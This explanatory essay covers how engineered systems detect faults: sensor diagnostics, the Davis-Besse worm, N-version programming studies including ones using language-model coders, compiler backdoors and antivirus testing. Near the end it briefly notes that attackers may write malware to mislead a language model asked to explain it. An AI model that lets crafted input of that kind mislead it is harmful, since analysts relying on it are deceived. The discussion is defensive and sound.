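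An engineer might set the alarm at an average gap of 0.4 degrees. If the noise follows a bell curve, it would exceed that gap about once in 16,000 checks. That is rare for one sensor, but software that checks 1,000 sensors every hour would produce one or two false alarms a day.

The gap could mean that either the thermometer or the flow meter is reading too high, because a true flow of 9.6 kilograms a second would also bring the outlet to about 50.8 degrees. A second thermometer farther along an insulated pipe can help distinguish the two. If it reads 50.0, the first thermometer is probably wrong, and if it reads 50.8, the flow meter or another input is more likely at fault. But if a technician calibrated both thermometers against the same faulty reference, both will read 0.8 degrees too high and the software will wrongly attribute the fault to the flow meter.

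### PRO-AID and monitoring at working plants

Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government, has developed a more elaborate version of this method called PRO-AID. A user supplies a diagram of a plant system's pipes and instruments, and the program builds a physics-based model from a library of pumps, valves, heat exchangers and other parts. It calculates values at points without sensors, which the developers call virtual sensors. The program then compares the calculated and measured values, using rules and a statistical test that allows for errors in the model and the measurements, and ranks the possible faults by probability. A large language model turns the result into an explanation that an engineer can question.

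If the program identifies a failed sensor, it removes that sensor from its calculations and continues with the rest. It also recalibrates its model as the plant operates, but a slow fault could then become part of the baseline.

Argonne tested PRO-AID at its experimental Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop and on several light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. The laboratory reports that the program correctly diagnosed faulty sensors and other problems. Nuclear plant operators also tried it on a full-scale simulator, and Argonne applied it to data from two US utilities. None of this was routine use at a working plant. Argonne's account is good evidence that the method can work, but without rates of missed faults or false alarms, it gives little indication of how often the program would mislead an operator.

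Working plants already monitor the condition of their equipment, and US rules require this monitoring at least once every refueling cycle or 24 months, whichever is shorter. Much of the work is still manual and done at fixed intervals, whether or not the equipment needs it. Godbole and colleagues examined how machine learning could help, but in July 2025 the NRC was still evaluating such tools through research.

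In one study, researchers built a neural network to estimate the size of a leak inside a reactor coolant pump from 53 plant measurements. They trained and tested it on data from a plant simulator. They knew the true size of each leak because they had set it themselves, but any error in the simulator could affect both the training and the test. Real leaks would provide a better check, but well-run plants have few of them.

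Plants still find many digital faults late. They discovered about 66 percent of the digital failures in the NRC report during normal operation and about 24 percent through testing.

### Why advice is safer than automatic action

An automated fault detector can compare hundreds of sensor readings continuously, which helps with isolated faults. However, a detector that reads the same sensors as the operator does not provide an independent check. If a shared fault distorts those sensors consistently, the detector may confirm the operator's mistake. Detecting a shared fault requires a measurement from outside that group of sensors, such as one from a portable instrument or a mechanical gauge.

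An advisory system does not alter the protection system. If it raises a false alarm, engineers waste time on an inspection, and if it misses a fault, the four channels can still trip the reactor. If it had authority over the channels, it could wrongly remove two healthy ones from the vote. With the two-vote rule still in force, both remaining channels would have to work, and with the earlier numbers the probability of missing a needed trip would rise from 0.000000004 to about 0.002.

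The Electric Power Research Institute's study found only one potential software failure of a whole safety system, and it came from an automated self-test, a feature meant to find faults. Under certain conditions, the self-test could have blocked the signals that start the injection of emergency cooling water. Operators could have started the injection by hand as a backup.

Advice has its own weakness, because operators need time to judge it and another way to check it. PRO-AID's written explanations can help an engineer find a flaw in the reasoning, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same readings as the diagnosis. A clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis may even make the mistake harder to notice.

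### Davis-Besse, January 2003

On 25 January 2003, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost a safety display to the Slammer worm, which spread between Microsoft database servers by sending copies of itself to random internet addresses. According to the NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), the company's firewall blocked the port the worm used, but the worm came in through a consultant's data line that connected behind the firewall. It then flooded the site network with traffic until the computers could no longer communicate.

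By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which stayed out of service for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The worm existed only in memory, so staff could remove it by shutting down the server. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it.

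The display was itself a safeguard. The NRC's *Control Room Design* records that US regulators called for such displays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, to help operators cope with accidents. CBS News quoted an NRC spokesman as saying that both of the lost systems monitor pressure and temperature during accidents but are not formally classed as safety equipment.

According to a press report circulated on the Information Security News mailing list, the worm did not affect a redundant analog backup to the display. The NRC's notice does not mention the backup, but it confirms that the plant's control and protection functions continued to work, although the losses burdened the operators. The claim about the backup is plausible because an analog instrument has no database server to infect, but it has weaker support than the rest of the account.

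The reactor had been shut down since February 2002 and contained no fuel, so the incident did not test how operators would manage an accident without the display. The NRC told Representative Edward Markey that the plant was "in a safely defueled condition". Markey replied that future worms would not attack only defueled plants and asked what would have happened at a running one. In February 2002, the NRC had warned plants about connections that bypass network protection, but the company's information technology staff handled the warning without telling the plant's computer engineers. After the infection, Davis-Besse installed the patch, put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks, and required staff to document every outside connection.

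## Whether separately written programs fail separately

A second program protects a plant or an aircraft only if it works when the first one fails. In 1978 Chen and Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed N-version programming as a way to get such programs. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a component called a voter selects the answer that most of them give.

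Hardware designers had long used voting among identical parts, which tend to wear out at different times. Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so different teams write the versions in the hope that their mistakes will differ. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, the voter would lack a correct majority on only about three inputs in a million.

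Supporters concluded from this arithmetic that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Testers could also run two versions against each other and accept any answer the versions agreed on, without working out the right answer themselves. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. All of these ideas depended on the versions rarely failing together.

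### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decided whether to launch an interceptor.

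The students were told not to discuss the project. Each received 15 sample inputs with correct outputs, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a single set would have filtered the same common faults out of all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events came every ten minutes, a million would amount to about twenty years of use.

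The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Even if the versions failed independently, some joint failures would happen by chance. To calculate the probability of a joint failure on an input, one uses each version's failure rate to find the probabilities that no version fails and that exactly one fails, then subtracts both from 1. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, puts the expected number of joint failures at about 127, a tenth of the number observed. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

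The researchers found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic that makes no difference, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision and gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Other programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, but these programmers handled only one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

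Shared teaching does not explain the result, since the common faults all appeared at both universities. Inexperience alone does not explain it either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other students.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three former students objected to the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the acceptance tests inadequate, and they thought a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said that experiments at UCLA had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered them in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

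The reply is convincing on most points. The average version had failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in one UCLA experiment, although that experiment may have used unusually difficult inputs. UCLA's most recent specification was longer, at 64 pages, because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves less room for diversity. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing how often the programs failed on the same input. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults is not evidence that programs fail independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did run that test, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

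The use of students is harder to defend, but the UCLA experiments had used students too. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce different results. They doubted that professionals' programs would fail together less often, because students' errors might well be more random.

Both sides could cite the same data on voting. A single version had an average failure rate of 0.0007, and a majority vote among three reduced it considerably, to 0.00004. But if the same 27 versions had failed independently, the average for three would have been about 0.000001, so the actual rate was 30 to 40 times higher. Reliability also varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

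### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x if we pick its programmer at random from everyone who might have written it. When θ(x) is high, many programmers get x wrong.

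Now pick two programmers independently. On a particular input x, both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, we average this over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Otherwise joint failures are more common than independence predicts, even though neither version was copied from the other. When one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

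Suppose that 99 percent of inputs have θ = 0.001 and the other 1 percent have θ = 0.5. The average failure rate of a version is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599. If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The actual probability is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times higher. When one version fails, the other also fails 42 percent of the time. This corresponds to a β of 0.42, far above the few percent usual for hardware.

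Voting among three versions lowers the failure rate here only from 0.0060 to 0.0050, because on the hard inputs a majority of three is wrong half the time, just like a single version. If θ were 0.6 on those inputs, a majority would be wrong 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single version. Eckhardt and Lee therefore asked whether there might be a best number of versions, beyond which adding more does harm.

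The model explains joint failure but cannot in practice predict it for a particular system. Measuring θ for even one input would take many separately written versions, so a company that can afford only two cannot do it. Engineers can instead test the finished pair. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure for engineers to be 99 percent confident that it fails at most once in a thousand demands. The same confidence in at most one failure in ten thousand takes about 46,000 demands, and engineers completed a test of that length for the main protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England.

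Civil aircraft have a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, or more than 500,000 years. Independence was attractive because it would have let engineers test two versions to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability.

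### Using different methods on purpose

The calculation above takes both programmers from the same population. A project can instead make its teams work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing methods, so that different inputs are hard for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. With θ_A for one method and θ_B for the other,

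P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose two methods each produce versions with the same failure rate as before, 0.00599, but the 1 percent of inputs that are hard for each method are easy for the other. The probability that a version from each method fails on the same input is then 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.001², or about 0.000011. That is less than a third of the independent rate and over 200 times lower than in the earlier example, although the individual versions are no more reliable.

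Nobody knows how to get such a result reliably. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive covariance in the data from the 1986 experiment and a negative one in an experiment they call rather contrived, which used deliberately planted errors. Even with a positive covariance, a pair of programs written using two equally good methods should on average fail together less often than a pair written using one. But methods are seldom equally good, and a second method that produces much worse programs can cancel the gain. In a vote among three versions, some combinations of different methods do worse than a single method.

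### The loss of Ariane 5

The guidance system of the European rocket Ariane 5 was redundant but not diverse. Its two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's motion and orientation, ran the same software on the same type of hardware, with one active and the other on standby. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both failed about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence. The rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 meters, broke up and exploded.

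The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to software carried over from Ariane 4. The program converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large, and the conversion caused an error that shut down the inertial reference unit. The calculation was part of an alignment function that had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

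The backup unit failed 72 milliseconds, or one data cycle, before the active unit, according to BTW Media. When the active unit also shut down, the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Shutting down would have been the right response to a random hardware fault in one unit, because a healthy unit could have taken over. But both units had the fault, so shutting down left the rocket with no estimate of its orientation, when even a rough one would have been better. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data.

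A second team writing a separate backup program might well have guarded that conversion and saved the rocket. But if the team's specification had also assumed Ariane 4's flight path, they could reasonably have decided that the value would never get so large. A realistic ground test with Ariane 5's own flight path would have exposed the fault without a second program.

### Dissimilar computers at Airbus

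On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew lands using backup procedures. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement on the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, where signals turn red if two programs give different outputs. Neither system has to identify which program is correct, because there is a safe way to continue without either program. These systems don't protect against both programs giving the same wrong output.

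An aircraft cannot disconnect all of its flight controls, so the later A320 was designed to stay controllable when a computer shuts down. It has two types of flight control computer, which different companies built around different processors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them. The software for each channel was written separately, so there are four programs in all. If the two channels disagree, the computer switches itself off and another takes over. The pilots also have a mechanical link to the rudder and to the trim of the tailplane, and no software error can affect that link.

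Boeing used different processors in its 777 but decided against separately written software. Keeping teams apart would have restricted contact between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. This argument is serious because, as Campbell pointed out about reactors, a second program may not remove errors in the requirements.

Operating experience does not show which company was right. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in systems with diverse programs, but they found too little published data to tell how much the diversity had helped. When aviation authorities certified the Airbus aircraft, they treated the diversity as an extra reason for confidence and did not rely on it.

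### Checking one compiler with another

Diversity can also expose deliberate tampering. A compiler translates human-written source code into the machine code a computer runs, and many compilers translate their own source code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password to the login program whenever it translates that program, and copies both of these behaviors into any compiler it translates. After translating the altered source code once, the attacker restores the original. The source code is then clean, but every later compiler built with the altered one inherits the tampering.

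In 2005, David Wheeler published a remedy that uses a second compiler of separate origin. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's clean source code, and the resulting program translates the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compiled itself from that source code, the final result should match it bit for bit. Hidden tampering in the suspect compiler will make the two differ.

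The second compiler can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates this one program correctly and does not contain the same tampering. This requirement is much weaker than independence on every input. An attacker can still defeat the check by corrupting both compilers, so it matters who made the second one and how it reached the user.

### When language models write the versions

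N-version programming was long too expensive for most software because writing three versions costs about three times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

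On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of these failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Models from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three languages.

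Ron and colleagues also found an ambiguity in how the specification defines angles, which changed the answer in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the common faults they found came from the specification, but this ambiguity means that some may have.

A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, which Ron and colleagues count as strong evidence for N-version programming. But the average for single programs is misleading because one program failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, and 131 is only a quarter below that. Voting was very good at overruling the one bad program but much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared. Of all possible groups of three, 68 percent had no failures, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

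A broader test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar result. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers kept only programs that passed three basic tests. In about 66 percent of pairs, the two programs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than expected by chance. For inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size, the figure was about 72 percent.

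The average program solved its problem completely 88 percent of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91 percent. Nogueira and colleagues compared each gain with the one that independent failures would have produced:

| Three programs that share | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| The same model | 27% |
| The same programming language | 37% |
| The same style of prompt | 41% |

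Groups that mixed models, languages or prompts each achieved 44 percent. Changing the model helped most and rewording the prompt hardly helped at all, which matters to anyone planning to have one AI model check another. But no combination beat the best single model. Programs from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, were right 98 percent of the time on their own, and the most reliable pair of models reached 97 percent.

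Test results alone sometimes made the programs look more diverse than they were. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same error. They relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged on it.

The study used contest problems that many programs got partly right, so its failure rates are a poor guide to everyday programming. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models of the time. Newer models will make fewer of these errors, but it is less clear that their remaining errors will be more independent. The stronger models in the study failed on more distinctive sets of inputs than the weaker ones, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

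## Antivirus software built from captured malware

Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs because their programmers find the same inputs hard. Antivirus products can also miss the same malware because their makers mostly learn from malware that somebody has already caught. An antivirus scanner is software that inspects other software, and it runs on the operating system it protects. Unlike Reaper, an early-1970s program that copied itself across a network to remove another program, a scanner stays on the computer where its owner installed it.

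### From a captured sample to a detection rule

The work starts when a company obtains a copy of a suspicious program, which analysts call a sample. Samples come from customers' computers, decoy machines that companies leave open to attack, and other security firms. Analysts usually run the sample on an isolated computer and record which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. Automated systems do most of this, because far more samples arrive than people could examine.

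The company then writes a detection rule. The simplest kind is a signature, a pattern of bytes that occurs in the malware but not in ordinary programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave a toy example. A virus puts 1234567 on the first line of every program it infects, and a scanner refuses to run any program that starts with that line. The scanner stops this virus completely, but not one with a different first line, even if the rest of the code is identical.

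Signatures can also be too broad. Before releasing a rule, the company tests it on a large collection of clean files, because a rule that matches part of Windows could disable every customer's computer at once. It then sends the rule out in an update or keeps it on its own servers, where a customer's scanner can look up a suspicious file. Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013), in *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, described how such lookups were replacing periodic updates. Millions of customers' computers sent reports to the servers, supplying material for the next rules.

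### Why the first victims pay for everyone else

An antivirus company can't write a signature for malware until the malware has reached somebody. Suppose a new program infects 1,000 computers an hour, and the company needs six hours from the first infection to get a signature to its customers. By then, 6,000 computers are infected. If the program would otherwise have spread at that rate for ten days, the signature prevents 234,000 of 240,000 infections, or 97.5 percent. The owners of the first 6,000 computers don't benefit from the signature, although their infections made it possible. If an attacker sends a program to only five people, the signature may come too late for all of them.

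Some companies have been slow to close this gap. *File detection test*, an early comparison by the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, found that some vendors added detection for a missed sample only after one of their own users reported it, even if the malware was widespread.

Large outbreaks can also get past up-to-date products. When Microsoft published *Our protection metrics October results*, its Malicious Software Removal Tool was scanning 600 to 700 million computers a month. In two months, the tool removed more than two million infections by one malware family, Sefnit, from computers with current antivirus protection. Many of the infections came through two previously legitimate programs, one of which claimed to protect users from browser add-ons. A scanner that had classified those programs as safe had no earlier malicious version to compare them with.

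### Heuristics and learned models

To catch malware that nobody has analyzed yet, companies also use heuristics, which are rules about traits or behavior common in malware. For example, a scanner might stop a program that suddenly starts rewriting hundreds of documents. But a compression tool may do the same thing for a good reason. As Cohen noted, "the services used by a virus are legitimate in legitimate uses." Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Comparative Review* (2017) described this kind of detection as "not perfect, but not powerless either", and heuristics do catch a useful share of new malware.

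Antivirus software can also detect malware with a learned model instead of handwritten rules. Developers collect files labeled as malicious or clean and describe each one by features such as its structure, the system functions it uses and the number of other computers that have it. They train the model to score files from these features, and the scanner blocks any file that scores above a threshold. The model can recognize a new program that resembles old malware.

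The threshold has to be strict because nearly all files are clean. Suppose a company's computers hold a million different files, ten of them malicious. A model that catches 90 percent of malware and wrongly flags one clean file in a thousand would raise nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. With a stricter threshold, it might flag only one clean file in 100,000 but catch 70 percent of the malware. It would then raise seven correct alarms and about ten false ones, which staff can handle, but it would miss three malicious files instead of one.

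Learned models depend heavily on their training data. If attackers change their methods, new malware looks less like that data. A wrong label can also spread, because a company that labels its samples with other companies' verdicts will train their mistakes into its own model. Two products can then make the same error even though different teams wrote them.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

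In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly in a changed form. Cohen had shown in 1984 that no program can identify all viruses without error.

Suppose there were a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus. Someone could then write a program called CV, for "contradictory virus", that runs D on CV's own code and acts on the answer:

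- If D's answer is "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
- If D's answer is "not a virus", CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

Since D is wrong in both cases, a perfect detector can't exist. Cohen argued that watching a program's behavior does not avoid the problem. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under the definition, but it does this only on certain inputs. To know in advance whether an input will trigger this behavior, a monitor would have to judge the input by its appearance, which the proof rules out.

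The proof assumes an idealized computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program could in principle check them all, but there are too many for this to be practical.

The proof rules out a detector that has no false positives and no false negatives across all possible programs. It does not give a minimum number of errors, and the errors need not involve programs that anyone uses. A scanner that calls CV a virus is wrong about one odd program that would have done nothing. A scanner could avoid all false negatives by blocking every program, but the computer would then be useless.

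Cohen saw that useful detection was still possible. Any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, and users might accept false alarms and some missed viruses in exchange for catching many others. Cohen also pointed out that any particular scheme can be beaten by some virus, so it made sense for defenders to use a variety of schemes. The only provably safe policy was isolation, in which users share no programs or data, and Cohen considered that unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

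### The Montreal field trial

The misses researchers have recorded in practice had more ordinary causes. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial, modeled on medical ones, that ran from November 2011 to February 2012. The researchers recruited 50 people around the Université de Montréal, about two-thirds of them students. Each participant bought a Windows 7 laptop at a reduced price and used it as their own, and payments for attending five sessions covered the cost. All the laptops ran the same Trend Micro antivirus product, with daily updates and scans. Every month the researchers inspected each laptop with other diagnostic tools and investigated any file they could not identify.

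The product detected 95 different threats on 19 of the 50 laptops, so at least 38 percent were exposed. The inspections and one user's report turned up 20 threats that the product had missed, on 10 laptops, or 20 percent. Six laptops were in both groups, so 23 were exposed to at least one threat.

"Infected" is a broad term here. Twelve of the missed threats were unwanted software, such as browser toolbars that redirected searches, and seven were adware, which displays advertisements. The last was a fake antivirus program that shut down every application except web browsers and asked for payment details. Excluding the 12 pieces of unwanted software lowers the share of infected users to 12 percent. Several months later, the product still did not flag any of the 19 files the researchers had captured. A slow update can't explain this, and it seems more likely that the company did not classify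 these programs as malicious.

The researchers measured the product's efficacy as the share of known threats it detected, which was 95 / (95 + 20), or 83 percent. Leaving out the unwanted software raises it to 92 percent. Two commercial laboratories had reported 98 and 99 percent for the same period. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues attributed the difference to real-life conditions, but more than half of it comes from counting unwanted software as a threat. The comparison is also slightly inexact because the product named in the 2018 paper is for businesses, whereas the one named in the 2013 report by Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues is for home users.

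With 50 participants, the 20 percent figure has a plausible range of roughly 11 to 33 percent. The trial had no group without antivirus software, so it could not measure how many infections the product prevented. The researchers suggested that one in three new computers would have been infected within four months without the software. That estimate assumes every blocked file would have caused an infection and that people would have behaved the same way without protection. Trend Micro helped fund the study, although the results were not favorable to its product.

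People who rated their computer skills highly had about five times the odds of encountering malware. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.0 to 29.7. One explanation the researchers offered was that confident users take more risks, which no laboratory test of a scanner would detect.

### Microsoft's telemetry

Microsoft's data covered far more computers but gave much less detail about each. At the Virus Bulletin conference in October 2016, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues presented a comparison of antivirus products based on telemetry, the data that installed software sends back to its maker. They used reports from the Malicious Software Removal Tool and from Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus product, on what they described as billions of machines. The removal tool came with Windows updates and ran regardless of which antivirus product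 was installed, so it could find infections that the product had missed.

The ranking of the products changed with users' age, gender and socio-economic status, so a single laboratory ranking can mislead many of the people who rely on it. The removal tool was a useful independent check on other companies' products, but it looked only for certain widespread malware, so a product could miss rare malware without falling in the ranking.

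*Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study with the same kind of data, covered about 32 million computers in 126 countries from June to September 2014. The average infection rate was 1.33 percent for computers whose antivirus software ran with current signatures throughout, and 21.43 percent for unprotected ones. Antivirus software probably did not cause all of this 16-fold difference. People who let it lapse may also neglect other updates, and some malware switches antivirus software off, in which case the infection caused the lack of protection.

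MajorGeeks' *Is your AV software running?* reported other Microsoft figures that show a smaller difference. The removal tool found malware on 0.6 percent of computers with working antivirus software, 2.2 percent of those with an expired product, and 2.4 percent of those with none. If the comparison is fair, most of the benefit comes from the steady supply of new rules.

The 2015 study also found more infections in countries where one antivirus company had a larger share of the market, after allowing for other factors. This fits Cohen's argument for varied defenses, but the evidence is weak. On its own, market share had no significant correlation with infections, and it was so closely tied to another measure of diversity in the analysis that their effects are hard to separate.

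### What current tests measure

The trial and the telemetry describe software and malware of more than ten years ago. For AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the laboratory ran 10,000 recent malware samples against 20 consumer products on Windows 11 in March 2026. Each product first scanned the samples without an internet connection and then with one. The testers ran any sample that it had still not detected, to see whether the product could block it or undo its changes. They also checked how many clean files each product wrongly flagged. The results for five of the products were:

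| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Protected overall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

On average, products missed about 880 of the 10,000 samples offline, 320 online and 21 once the samples had run. The drop from 320 to 21 shows how much companies now rely on watching what a program does. F-Secure and TotalAV blocked the most malware, but AV-Comparatives gave them a lower award than it gave ten other products because of their false alarms.

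Ten of the 20 brands use one of three detection engines, from Avast, Avira or Bitdefender. Avast, AVG and Norton share an engine and had identical results in every column, so a company that put Norton on half of its computers and AVG on the other half would gain almost no diversity.

Near-perfect scores are common in other tests too. AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025) reports that 15 products blocked an average of 100 percent of 401 samples, so the test barely distinguishes them. Even a perfect score is uncertain when the test is small. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used 200 malicious web addresses, and a product that blocks all 200 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In the longer version of this test, AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), seven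 of the same 20 products earned the top award. These included TotalAV but not four products with top awards in the March test.

These tests are weak evidence of how well the products protect an attack's first victims. For the March test, AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and gave the products their latest updates before testing them a month later, so companies had had weeks to write rules for the samples. The web tests use live threats and come closer to the first hours of an attack, but the products can download updates before each test case. According to AV-Comparatives' *How does the Real-World Protection Test differ from traditional static on-demand detection*, the results show protection "under optimal conditions".

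Testers also favor widespread malware when choosing samples, so a high score gives little assurance to someone an attacker has singled out. SE Labs partly addressed this in *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) by including targeted attacks that used well-established techniques. Most tests also count every miss equally, as *Does prevalence matter?* (2015) pointed out, although one missed program may harm a single person and another thousands.

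Testers, like antivirus companies, can only use malware that somebody has found. Malware that nobody has captured is missing from both the scanner's rules and the test, so no score can show how much of it there is. The Montreal researchers reduced this problem by inspecting the computers themselves, but few others have repeated such an expensive exercise.

### How attackers and defenders adapt

Malware authors change their programs in response to antivirus software, which they can buy to see what it detects. A detection rate measured this year is therefore a poor guide to next year's, and errors that two products share are especially useful to an attacker. Antivirus companies respond by keeping some of their detection on their own servers, which AV-Comparatives says makes it harder for malware authors to adapt quickly to new rules.

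AI has sped up parts of this contest. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), a PR Newswire press release, reports that in September 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-linked group that had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to automate up to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. It also reports that 11 of 14 products passed AV-Comparatives' 2026 test of protection against multi-stage attacks. That is a lower success rate than the consumer tests suggest, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

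If automation lets attackers write separate malware for each small group of victims, signatures will become less useful because each one will protect fewer people. Behavioral rules should be less affected as long as the new malware acts like known malware when it runs.

Defenders can also use a language model to read a suspicious program and explain what it appears to do, which helps an analyst who has hundreds to review. The analyst still needs to check the explanation by running the program in isolation, because the attacker may have written the code to mislead the model.

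### How far antivirus software succeeded

Against widespread malware, antivirus software has almost certainly prevented much more harm than it has caused. Current products block nearly all common samples in tests, and even in the Montreal trial the product stopped more than 80% of known threats. The size of the benefit is less certain because nobody has run a large trial that randomly left some computers unprotected, and such a trial would be hard to justify. Antivirus software has a much weaker record against new or targeted malware.

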